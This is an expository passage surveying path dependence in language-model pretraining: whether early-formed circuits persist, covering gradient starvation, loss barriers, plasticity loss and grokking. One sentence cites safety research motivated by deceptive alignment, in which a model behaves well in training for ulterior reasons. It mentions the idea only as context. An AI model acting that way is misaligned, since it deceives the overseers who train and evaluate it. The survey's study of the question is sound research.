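# Path dependence in predictive pretraining: whether structure formed early survives to the end

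## What path dependence means and how it is measured

In machine learning, path dependence is the degree to which a finished model depends on the course of its training, and not only on the overall data and objective. Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks because they started from different random weights or processed the data in a different order. For language models, the question mainly concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text.

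A language model takes a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining starts from random weights, which give useless predictions, and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text, computes which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. This is gradient descent. Its plain form with randomly drawn batches is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers mostly train large models with refinements such as Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight.

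A number called the seed fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use these to find out what the model could do a tenth or half of the way through, and can sometimes isolate a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation such as matching a closing bracket to its opening one.

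Suppose two training runs see the same text and end with nearly the same score. One first learned the crude rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun and later added exceptions, while the other learned from the start to look for the subject. The two models may compute agreement differently, and they may give different answers on a kind of sentence that the text never contained. Whether such differences arise in real pretraining, and whether they last, depends first of all on how much the score constrains the way a model computes its predictions.

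### What the loss determines

The score that gradient descent lowers in pretraining is the log loss, or cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Write p(c) for how often a context c occurs, p(x|c) for the true probability of token x after it, and q(x|c) for the model's. The loss then splits into two parts:

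$$L(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\Big[H\big(p(\cdot|c)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|c)\,\|\,q(\cdot|c)\big)\Big]$$

H is the entropy, the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because the same words can continue in several ways. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of p log(p/q). It is the extra loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p.

Suppose that after some context the next word is "the" with true probability 0.7 and "a" with probability 0.3, and that the model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Its average loss there is −(0.7 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.4), or 0.6325 nats, made up of 0.6109 of entropy and 0.0216 of divergence. Only the divergence can shrink with further training. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so we can't tell from a measured loss how much of it a better model could avoid. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) avoided this problem by training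 on text from artificial generators whose true probabilities are known, so the divergence could be computed directly.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only where q equals p. So every context that occurs in the data has exactly one best prediction, the true distribution. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this kind of uniqueness. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires a training objective whose only global minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a rational observer would hold after seeing the data.

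However, the guarantee holds only at the minimum loss, which real models do not reach. In the example above, a second model that gives "the" a probability of 0.789 has a loss of 0.6327 nats, practically the same as the model that gives 0.6. Because one probability is too low and the other too high, the divergence between the two models is about 0.09 nats, roughly four times the divergence of either from the true distribution. Two models with equal loss can therefore make different predictions, even on text that the data covers.

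The average loss weights each context by its frequency, p(c). A context that occurs once per million tokens, with a loss of 5 nats each time, adds 0.000005 nats to the average. A context that never occurs adds nothing, whatever the model predicts. *SequenceMatch* (2023), which proposes other training objectives for text generation, gives this as a reason to look beyond the KL divergence, which leaves behaviour outside the data essentially undetermined.

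Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed in a small experiment that models with the same test loss can behave differently on strings unlike their training data. They trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in its training data, and checked whether its completions still made the counts match. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. Two other models received an extra training signal on such openings, which was helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their scores on the rule-breaking strings differed widely.

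The experiment shows that models with the same loss can behave differently. The extra signal was added to create this difference, so the experiment does not measure how much ordinary runs with the same loss differ in behaviour.

Almost the same is true of contexts that occur, but very rarely. Reizinger and colleagues proved that a model can be arbitrarily close in divergence to an idealised model that picks up tasks from examples in its prompt, yet lack that ability. Their construction swaps the two most likely answers after a few long prompts. Longer prompts are rarer, so swapping the answers after them adds less to the divergence.

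### Many networks for one set of predictions

A network's internals are even less constrained than its predictions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same. One such change is to reorder the neurons of a layer together with their connections. A layer of 1,000 interchangeable neurons has 1,000! orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Another change applies to a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which passes positive signals on and blocks negative ones. Doubling all of its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. The attention layers of a transformer allow a family of similar exchanges between two of their weight matrices.

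These differences are harmless in themselves, but they make comparing two runs weight by weight almost meaningless. They can also have effects later. Reizinger and colleagues describe work that embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Ordinary training of the larger network favoured a different solution with the same pretraining loss, and after further training on new tasks the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy.

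Networks can also differ in ways that no relabelling explains. A network turns each context into a list of numbers, its representation, from which it computes probabilities. If two models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere (and use all the dimensions they have), their final representations agree up to an invertible linear map, roughly a rotation and stretching. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this agreement is no longer guaranteed when the probabilities match only approximately. They construct pairs of models in which the divergence between the predictions shrinks towards zero while the representations stay fixed, with no linear map relating them. The construction makes the predictions nearly certain, which is more realistic for labelled images than for open-ended text. They also found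 substantial differences between the representations of image classifiers that performed about equally well, and in synthetic tests wider networks had more similar representations.

Finally, a unique optimum does not guarantee that training reaches it. The log loss is convex in the predictions, meaning that averaging two models' predictions gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. It therefore has no local minima above the lowest loss. But gradient descent changes the weights, and the loss is not convex in the weights. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, where the correct value of ab is 1. With squared error and an input of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is convex in the product ab but not in the two weights separately. It has minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 1. The gradient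 there is zero, so gradient descent that starts at exactly this point never moves.

In the toy case, a small nudge is enough to escape. Larger networks can have traps that are harder to escape. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023) cites a proof by Safran and Shamir that networks with few weights relative to their task generally have many local minima that are not optimal, whereas in networks with more weights than they need, the minima usually form a high-dimensional surface that appears connected. Language models have billions of weights but usually train on many more tokens than that, so neither result applies directly to them.

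The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that the functions a fixed architecture can compute form a set with arbitrarily large holes. The average of two networks' outputs is therefore often a function that no network of that architecture can produce, so the loss does not form a simple bowl over the functions the network can compute. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) points out that gradient descent can also come to rest at a function that is not the best even among nearby ones. Training may thus end at a function other than the one with the lowest loss.

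### A definition with eight parts

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, framed the question the way safety researchers mostly discuss it. It defines path dependence as how much a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training and the course that training takes. At one extreme, the circuits that form early determine the outcome, vary from run to run and never disappear. At the other, all runs converge, and later circuits routinely replace early ones. Hebbar and Hubinger took no position on which extreme is closer to the truth. They cared about the question because arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for ulterior reasons, often depend on the answer.

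Their main service was to take the idea apart. They list eight properties, which they suspect go together but which could come separately.

Three of them compare finished models. They cover how much runs with different seeds vary, how much changes when the set-up changes slightly (as when two laboratories follow the same recipe with different details), and whether models that differ fall into distinct clusters or spread along a continuum. In the post's example of distinct clusters, a model might store the fact that apples are red in two neurons of its third layer or in one attention head of its second, but never in a mixture of the two.

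Another three questions concern how a single run develops over time. If clusters exist, are they stable, so that a model that enters one early returns to it after a small push? Can the final model's properties be predicted by inspecting it halfway through training? Do early circuits survive, or does more general machinery form late and replace them? Hebbar and Hubinger thought that such a replacement would be devastating for path dependence.

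Researchers can test sensitivity to early intervention by adding a few special examples or a little human feedback in the first part of training and checking whether the end result changes. The last property, whether the inductive bias has a closed form, is more theoretical. An inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to reach one solution than another that fits the data equally well. It has a closed form if one can tell which of two solutions training is more likely to find by comparing them on paper, for example by counting their parts. If one must first work out what forms in the first tenth of training, then what forms next given that, and so on, there is no closed form.

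Hebbar and Hubinger also reduce the list to two questions: how well does the half-trained model predict the final one, and how well does a different run predict it? They rightly leave open whether these are opposite ends of one scale. If every run passes through the same crude stage and then leaves it behind, another run predicts the final model perfectly and the half-trained model predicts it badly. Persistence, the survival of a particular early-formed structure to the end of training, is narrower than path dependence, because an early accident can determine which structure forms later and then disappear.

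In the comments under the post, Robert Kirk doubted that one answer holds across machine learning. He wrote that some training processes are surely path dependent and others may not be. Low path dependence is harder to establish, he argued, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Hubinger agreed, and added that developers could then treat path dependence as a choice. Another commenter expected low path dependence for the loss and moderate to high path dependence for particular representations and behaviours, which fits the mathematics above fairly well.

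Another exchange concerned what counts as path dependence. One commenter expected practically none in most current architectures because results replicate so reliably. A respondent countered with a toy network, 500 neurons wide, that was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then without it. The network kept a different boundary between its two classes from the one it learned with no penalty at all, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. The respondent added that an end state that would arise by chance once in 10¹⁵ runs can still be easy to reach on purpose, since selecting it takes only about 50 bits. The first commenter accepted this but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the runs that training would normally produce.

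Both usages make sense, but experiments have to distinguish them. Comparing seeds measures how much models vary by chance, and a small spread between seeds is not evidence that the models can't be steered. Intervening early in training measures how far someone could steer them.

### How to measure it

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measure how much a training recipe's final test accuracy depends on the overall size of the random initial weights. They vary that size and keep the rest of the recipe fixed. For each size, they average the final test accuracy over ten seeds, then subtract the lowest average from the highest. The difference is the recipe's "initialization memory".

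They applied it to image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Under plain SGD with small steps, every starting size led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training pictures, but accuracy on new pictures ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. With Adam, AdamW and the newer method Muon, the spread was between 4.0 and 4.7 points. Starting size also mattered little under SGD when larger steps were combined with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. A well-tuned standard recipe brought the spread to zero.

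This supports Kirk's doubt, since the same network trained on the same data can depend on its initial weights for a long time or not at all, depending on the recipe. The result is only loosely comparable to language model pretraining. Language models usually train with AdamW, which suggests that they would lose the effect of the initial weights' size, but a recipe can erase that coarse feature and still preserve which of two circuits happened to form. These classifiers also saw the same pictures hundreds of times and had no errors left to correct on them, while a language model sees mostly fresh text and continues to be penalized for poor predictions.

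Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, take two language model training runs that differ in seed, compute the divergence between their next-token probabilities in each context, and average the results. Models that fitted the data perfectly would all make the same predictions. On the Pythia models, an open family with many saved checkpoints and several seeds per size, the runs grew less alike during one early phase while each was still improving, so this could not have been seen from their falling loss curves. The measure can also help identify runs that went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that two of the nine reseeded 410-million-weight Pythia models differ greatly from the others, and both had sudden jumps in loss during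 training.

Comparing seeds shows that runs differ but not why, because a seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, and the optimiser also keeps a memory of earlier steps. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) therefore recommends an experiment called branch-and-hold. The experimenter trains a model to some point and saves everything, including the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data, then makes two copies and changes one thing in one of them. Both copies receive the same batches for a set window and train to the end, and the experimenter compares their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The whole procedure is then repeated with several seeds.

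Their survey also gives the lifetime of each kind of memory. The optimiser's running averages lose half their content in 69 steps with a decay factor of 0.99, a common setting, and in 693 steps with 0.999. Pretraining runs last 100,000 steps or more, so any effect of the first thousand steps that survives to the end must be stored in the weights. The order of updates can leave such an effect because, on a non-convex loss surface, training on batch A and then batch B leads to a different point than training on B and then A.

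### What the early structure costs

Whether training creates pressure to remove an early structure depends on how much that structure increases the loss. There are three cases, and evidence for one is only weak evidence about the others.

An early structure that increases the loss may disappear later in training. The best-known case is grokking, the late jump from memorised examples to a general rule. To show that a structure has disappeared, researchers need to identify it inside the network and compare checkpoints from before and after. A change in behaviour is not enough, since the old circuit may still be there, overridden by a newer one. To check, researchers have to switch off parts of the network and see what the rest does.

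An early structure may also persist even though it raises the loss. This is harder to establish, because one must show that the same network could have done better. The clearest evidence is a second run with the same architecture, data and number of steps, but without the early structure, that ends at a lower loss. Even then, the structure may just be disappearing slowly. Das and colleagues checked for this by extending their low-step SGD runs from 300 passes through the data to 5,000, and the spread stayed essentially the same. Few people have the compute to run such a check on a large language model, so a finding of persistence there usually holds only for a given training budget.

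In the remaining case, the structure does not increase the loss, either because it affects only situations that never appear in the data or because it computes the right answers by a different method. Minimizing the loss therefore does not directly favor removing it. Other parts of training may still weaken it, since weight decay shrinks weights that no prediction needs and unrelated updates can disturb a circuit. A test requires two models with matching loss, inputs from outside the training distribution on which they might differ, and a controlled difference in their early training that can explain the result.

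No measurement can show that the added loss is exactly zero, though. If the difference in loss between two models varies by about 0.5 nats from token to token, a comparison over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0005 nats. The rare context from earlier, which adds 5 nats once in a million tokens, shifts the average by a hundredth of that standard error. Gradient descent may or may not respond to so small a difference over a long run, but an evaluation of that size could not distinguish the two models.

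## Why an early solution can outlast a better one

Gradient descent does not compare solutions. A better solution elsewhere makes no difference unless its small steps happen to lead there before training ends.

Several things can keep a network from replacing an early solution with a better one. The early solution may leave so little error that the better one gets almost no gradient, or the cases where the better one helps may be very rare. Reaching the better solution may require passing through weights with a higher loss. The network may also have lost some of its ability to change.

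### Gradient starvation

When a network must choose between two answers, its logit z for the right one is the logarithm of the odds it gives that answer, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With log loss, the gradient from this example is proportional to the residual, which is one minus that probability. If the network gives both answers equal odds, z is 0 and the residual is 0.5. Once an early feature has pushed z to 5, the probability is 0.9933 and the residual is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. If a second feature could also have predicted the answer, this example now trains it about 75 times more slowly.

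Suppose that every example contains both features and that one is three times as strong as the other. Under plain gradient descent from zero, the weight on the stronger feature grows three times as fast. Since the feature is also three times as strong, it contributes nine times as much to the logit z. When z reaches 5, the stronger feature has contributed 4.5 and the weaker one 0.5. Without the stronger feature, the weaker one would still have brought z to 5, but later.

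*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the broader definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified setting: a very wide two-class network trained with log loss and weight decay, with two coupled features of unequal strength.

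An experiment in the same work shows the effect and its limit. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clusters of points. When a straight line could barely separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not change this. After a slight shift of the points, no straight line could separate the clusters, and the same kind of network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates, because the remaining errors kept the gradient from vanishing.

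Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version. They joined an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to an image of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and scrambling the vehicle half left their outputs essentially unchanged. One of these networks could reach 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles when only the vehicle identified the class.

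Ignoring the vehicles did not hurt these networks' performance on the training distribution. In another experiment, the early feature was less predictive than the alternatives. Shah and colleagues built data with one simple feature that predicted the class 95% of the time and many complex ones that each predicted it perfectly. Along each complex feature, the class alternated across seven bands of values. Small networks learned the complex features and scored 100% on new data when the simple feature was absent. When it was present, the same networks relied on it alone and scored 94–95%. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

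The networks had evidently memorised most of the exceptions to the simple feature, since their accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%. Memorising the exceptions removes their gradient as well, so the simple feature's errors did not push the networks towards the better solution. A language model that sees mostly fresh text has much less opportunity to memorise exceptions.

Without memorisation, starvation is limited. On an example that the early feature gets wrong with z = −5, the residual is 0.9933, or 148 times the residual on an example it gets right with z = 5. Log loss also penalises such overconfidence. For a feature that is right 95% of the time, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.95, where z is 2.94. The residual is then 0.05 on the 95% of examples it gets right and 0.95 on the rest. Their contributions to the gradient cancel for the early feature's own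 weight, but for a second feature that is always right they add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth of the initial 0.5. Starvation would therefore slow the learning of this second feature about fivefold but not stop it, provided that even a partly learned version helps, which is much less true of a detector for seven alternating bands.

In natural text the same context can continue in several ways, so no model can bring every residual to zero, and the average is what matters. In the earlier example, where "the" is the next word 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the gradient on its logit has an average size of 0.1 and pushes the probability up. This average reaches zero only when the model gives the true probability, and by then no other solution could have a lower loss in that context. Starvation by itself therefore explains why a model may learn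 only one of two equally good methods. A worse method lasts only if something else holds the better one back, such as memorised exceptions or a rule that is hard to build piece by piece.

### When the better solution rarely matters

Errors on rare examples keep their large residuals but add little to the total gradient. In *Gradient Starvation*, a network was trained to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. The network classified 94.6% of test pictures correctly overall, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group. Adding a penalty on large logits, which stops the residuals on easy pictures from shrinking so far, raised accuracy on this group to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. The same architecture could therefore classify the rare group far more accurately than it did after ordinary training.

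In language modelling the rare cases can be far rarer. Suppose that an early solution and a better one differ on only one token in 100,000, where the early solution gives the right token a probability of 0.01 and the better one 0.9. The early solution's loss on that token is higher by ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the difference is 4.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000045 nats per token, which is less than a tenth of the standard error of the million-token comparison described earlier.

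A batch of 500,000 tokens contains about five such cases. Each has a residual of 0.99, so it pushes the weights strongly toward the better solution, but the other 499,995 tokens also push on the weights. If those pushes are about as strong and point in random directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the consistent push from the rare cases grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The two are equal after 10 billion tokens, or 20,000 batches. If the difference matters only once in 10 million tokens, they are equal after 100 trillion tokens.

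This estimate is too pessimistic if the network already has neurons that respond only in the rare context, because most other tokens then don't change those neurons' weights. Adam also enlarges the updates to weights whose gradients are usually small. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tested how much rarity itself matters by training small transformers on a task that required combining several earlier tokens. Diluting the task with random tokens did not slow learning over an eightfold range, because random tokens contain nothing to learn. Diluting it with 24 different copying tasks, more than the network had attention heads, slowed learning more than proportionally. When the main task's share fell to somewhere between 0.5% and 0.1%, learning became unreliable and then failed.

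Rarity mattered in these runs because other learning competed for the same parts of the network. This competition could also remove what a network had already learned. Dong first let the circuit form, then reduced the share of the data that supported it. After 30,000 more steps, all eight runs still had the circuit at a share of 2%, two had it at 0.1%, and none had it at zero. An early structure may disappear in the same way if the text it depends on later becomes scarce. Weight decay also penalizes any extra circuit, and the penalty may exceed a gain as small as 0.000045 nats.

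### Loss barriers and escape times

In the earlier toy network with loss (ab − 1)², two equally good solutions lay on either side of a point with higher loss. If one had been worse, a network could have been stuck there, because every small step away would have raised the loss. The height of the barrier is the extra loss on the easiest way out. But random batches make the steps noisy, and a run of lucky steps can carry the network over the barrier.

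Physicists have a law for the average time a particle needs to escape from a hollow when heat shakes it:

$$\tau \approx \tau_0\, e^{\Delta E/T}$$

Here ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the strength of the noise and τ₀ is roughly the time one attempt takes. If the barrier is 5 times the noise, escape takes about 148 attempts. If it is 10 times the noise, escape takes about 22,000. In the simplest model of SGD, T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Halving the learning rate would then raise the barrier-to-noise ratio from 5 to 10, and escape would take about 148 times as many attempts.

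Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, studied one source of such barriers, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. As they increased the penalty, networks with at least two hidden layers suddenly lost what they had learned, while networks with one hidden layer lost it gradually. Richer data, including handwritten digits, produced several transitions. Such sudden jumps allow hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history. At the same penalty, a network that has already learned a feature keeps it, while one that has not does not learn it.

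The barrier arises because a half-formed feature can add more in penalty than it removes in error. Suppose a feature passes through three layers, with a weight of size a in each. Its effect on the output is a³, while the penalty is proportional to a². With a correlation of 0.8 between feature and output, a penalty strength of 0.32 and a = 0.1, the feature reduces the error by about 0.0008 and adds 0.0048 in penalty. Gradient descent therefore removes the half-formed feature, even if the finished one would reduce the error by more than it adds in penalty. With two layers, the benefit and the penalty both grow with a², so there is no barrier.

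Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, then deliberately trapped networks. Their network was linear, meaning it only multiplied its inputs by weight matrices. It had three layers and 170 weights, and its data contained two features to learn. They first trained it under a penalty so strong that it kept only one feature, then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and kept training. The network stayed as it was for about 5,500 passes through the data, then abruptly learned the second feature. Networks that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000 passes. A network with random initial weights and the same penalty learned both features in about 10 passes.

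States like the one-feature state are metastable, meaning that they last a long time but not forever. When Ersoy and Wiesner repeated the experiment with five learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate (R² = 0.991), roughly as predicted.

The barrier heights fit less well. The escape times imply a barrier of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculated only 0.003 along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which a network with 170 weights can move. But solving their equation for the stated settings gives a barrier of about 0.03. It also gives the two-feature solution a total loss, including the penalty, about 0.02 higher than that of the one-feature solution, although the two-feature solution predicts better. The experiment is good evidence that a network's history can keep it in a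 worse-predicting state for hundreds of times as long as learning normally takes, but weaker evidence for the particular formula. The networks with random initial weights did not get trapped, so the closest parallel in pretraining would be an unusual early stage rather than an unlucky seed.

The escape law does not carry over directly to large transformers because SGD noise differs from thermal noise, which is equally strong in every direction and in every state. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that SGD noise tends to be strongest in directions where the loss curves most steeply, and that it changes as the weights change. It can nearly vanish at a solution that fits every example. Some researchers also find occasional very large jumps, but others dispute the cause, and in language models the jumps may simply reflect the uneven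 frequencies of words.

These differences alter the predictions. Huang and Deng cite theoretical work by Mori and colleagues on squared error, in which escape time depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier. The time then grows as a power of the inverse learning rate rather than exponentially. If the power were 3, halving the learning rate would make escape take 8 times as long, a much smaller increase than the exponential law predicts. Dong tested six ordinary training settings in small transformers, including batch size, learning rate and dropout, and found that none acted as a temperature.

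Large networks may also have fewer barriers to cross. Huang and Deng describe many studies in which curved paths of nearly constant low loss connect separately trained solutions. When one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's, even the straight line between the two solutions often has almost no barrier. The solutions in these studies are already good, though, so the results do not show that an easy path leads from a crude circuit to a better one. A flat path also has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Finally, AdamW applies weight decay separately from the loss, so the barrier formula for penalized linear networks does not directly apply to it.

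### Loss of plasticity

Even without a barrier, a better solution can't form if the network has become bad at learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks, some based on ImageNet pictures and some on learning from rewards. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network.

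An earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), identified three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity. More and more units give a constant output, the average size of the weights grows, and the network's internal representation uses fewer independent dimensions.

The mechanism is clearest for the constant units. A ReLU neuron is called dead if its input is negative for every example. It then outputs zero, and no gradient reaches its incoming weights, so it cannot take part in a new circuit. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that weight decay then shrinks the neuron's weights with no gradient to counteract it. In the 2023 experiments, methods that stopped neurons from dying greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, which suggests that dead neurons are one of its causes. Many language models use smoother neurons that rarely switch off completely,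 so the effect should be weaker in those models.

As weights grow, a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%, so a network with large weights needs more steps to reorganise. However, weight size is not a reliable sign of this problem. In experiments with a changing series of ImageNet tasks, *Load Balancing Neurons* found that weight size differed more between the two architectures than between the training methods.

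A falling learning rate has a similar effect by design. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, the last half of training contains a quarter of the total step size and the last tenth only 1%. A better circuit that begins to form near the end may not have time to develop. Raising the learning rate makes the weights mobile again, so the network has not been damaged.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the most direct evidence on language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was absent from its earlier training, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They kept the learning rate constant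 after a short warm-up and reset the optimiser for every language, so neither a falling learning rate nor old running averages could explain the decline in learning speed.

At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese, but later the trend reversed in every model. The reversal came immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. By then that model had seen 280 billion tokens, more than 3,000 per weight. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the onset came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. They also found some loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed constant, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. They measured dormant units, growing weights and inactive attention heads, but could not identify a single cause.

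The test measured how fast a model learns a new language, not whether it replaces an old circuit with a better one. The result makes it more plausible that such replacement is slow late in a long run, but the models were still learning Vietnamese, only somewhat less efficiently.

### A proposed rate law

Dong argues that a single equation describes both how circuits form and how networks lose the ability to form them. The rate at which a circuit appears is

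$$J=N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K}-D$$

N is the number of free places in the network where the circuit could form, such as attention heads without another job, and ν is how often an attempt to form it occurs. σ(c) depends on c, the share of useful data, and is zero when c is below a threshold. K is the number of parts that must come together at once, β is the difficulty of each part, and D is the rate at which circuits fall apart. On this account, an early solution blocks a later one by occupying the free places.

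The best evidence for this idea comes from a Pythia model with 70 million weights that had not yet formed the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the last time. Dong trained the model on ordinary text for a while and then added passages with repetitions. When the repetitions were added without delay, the circuit formed after about 506 steps. After 600 or 1,200 steps of ordinary text, it took about 1,110 steps to form, and after 3,600 it did not form in 4,400 further steps. The loss on held-out ordinary text had meanwhile fallen from 5.46 to 1.63, so it did not reveal the problem.

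Resetting parts of the model helped to locate the cause. The circuit formed in all six runs after Dong randomised the weights that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, but in none of six after he randomised the weights that determine what the heads pass on. Occupied attention heads are therefore a convincing explanation in this model. The circuit also formed without a reset when repetitions made up at least 72% of the data, so the obstacle was not permanent.

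The general equation has much weaker support. Its central claim is that waiting time grows exponentially with the number of parts, but the direct measurements cover only two to four parts, where a straight line fits slightly better than an exponential (R² of 0.989 against 0.980). Dong also withdrew some of these measurements because, in one task, the networks with three or more parts to combine had found a shortcut that needed only two. The shortcut formed quickly but gave answers close to chance wherever it did not apply, so this is an example of networks learning an easily built solution instead of a more accurate one.

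A separate experiment tested whether the number of missing parts alone determines how long a circuit takes to complete. Circuits with three, four and five parts, each missing three, took 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps. These results agree with the equation, but any value from 1,275 to 8,050 steps is compatible with all three, so the test could have missed a considerable difference.

Other predictions failed. Dong had assumed that each free attention head faces a constant chance of becoming occupied. The early rate implied that 0.003 heads out of 32 would still be free after 16,000 steps, but 5 were, and he dropped the assumption. When the equation was tested on three untried combinations of settings, its predictions were off by 1.3% and 8.4% in two of them and by 112% in the third, which lay close to the threshold for useful data. Dong calls this last error an expected sign of parts competing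 for capacity, but because the equation becomes unreliable near the threshold, it is of little use for rare data, where the question of persistence is hardest.

β also varies widely, from about 0.23 in Pythia to at least 2.4 in one of the small test networks, so researchers must fit it separately for each system. The thermal interpretation of the exponential depends on an unproved assumption about how SGD explores the weights. The attention-head results are worth considering on their own, but the equation is better seen as a way to organise measurements than as an established law.

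A network can lose the ability to form a particular circuit, under a particular mixture of data, long before its general ability to learn declines. Dong's model with 70 million weights failed to form one circuit after a delay of 3,600 steps, while the 83-million-weight model of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained for more than 500,000 steps before it began to learn a new language less efficiently.

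### Permanent, or only longer than the run

Almost none of these mechanisms preserves an early solution permanently. Starvation and rarity weaken the gradient towards a better one, but some gradient remains as long as the early solution makes errors that the network has not memorised. Noise eventually carries a network over a finite barrier if the noise does not fade. A neuron that is off for every input can stay off indefinitely, but changes in earlier layers may switch it on again.

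A training run, however, has a fixed length. If the exponential escape law holds and each attempt takes 100 steps, a network facing a barrier 5 times the noise takes about 15,000 steps on average to escape its early state. After a run of 100,000 steps, only about one network in 800 would still be there. With a barrier 10 times the noise, the average rises to 2.2 million steps, and about 96% of networks would still be in their early state after the same run. That state would look permanent in almost every experiment, even though the networks would eventually leave it.

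Repeating the run may not show whether networks would eventually escape an early structure. If ten networks all keep the structure for 100,000 steps, and escape is equally likely at every step, the result rules out an average escape time below about 330,000 steps at 95% confidence. The average could still be a million steps, or the networks might never escape.

Whether an early structure would last indefinitely or is only disappearing slowly may not matter to someone who uses the finished model, since a circuit that would have disappeared after ten times as much training is still there and works. It matters once training resumes, because a higher learning rate, or data in which the rare cases become common, can remove a slowly disappearing structure that survived pretraining.

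## Grokking: when a better solution replaces an early one

Some early solutions disappear. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, with no change to the data or settings, moves to a rule that also works on new examples. Researchers can describe this replacement in unusual detail because they have identified the circuit that implements the later rule and traced its growth across checkpoints.

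### The original finding

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect, in a transformer with about 400,000 weights that learned division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic keeps only remainders, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained on half of all the equations, and had to predict the answers to the rest.

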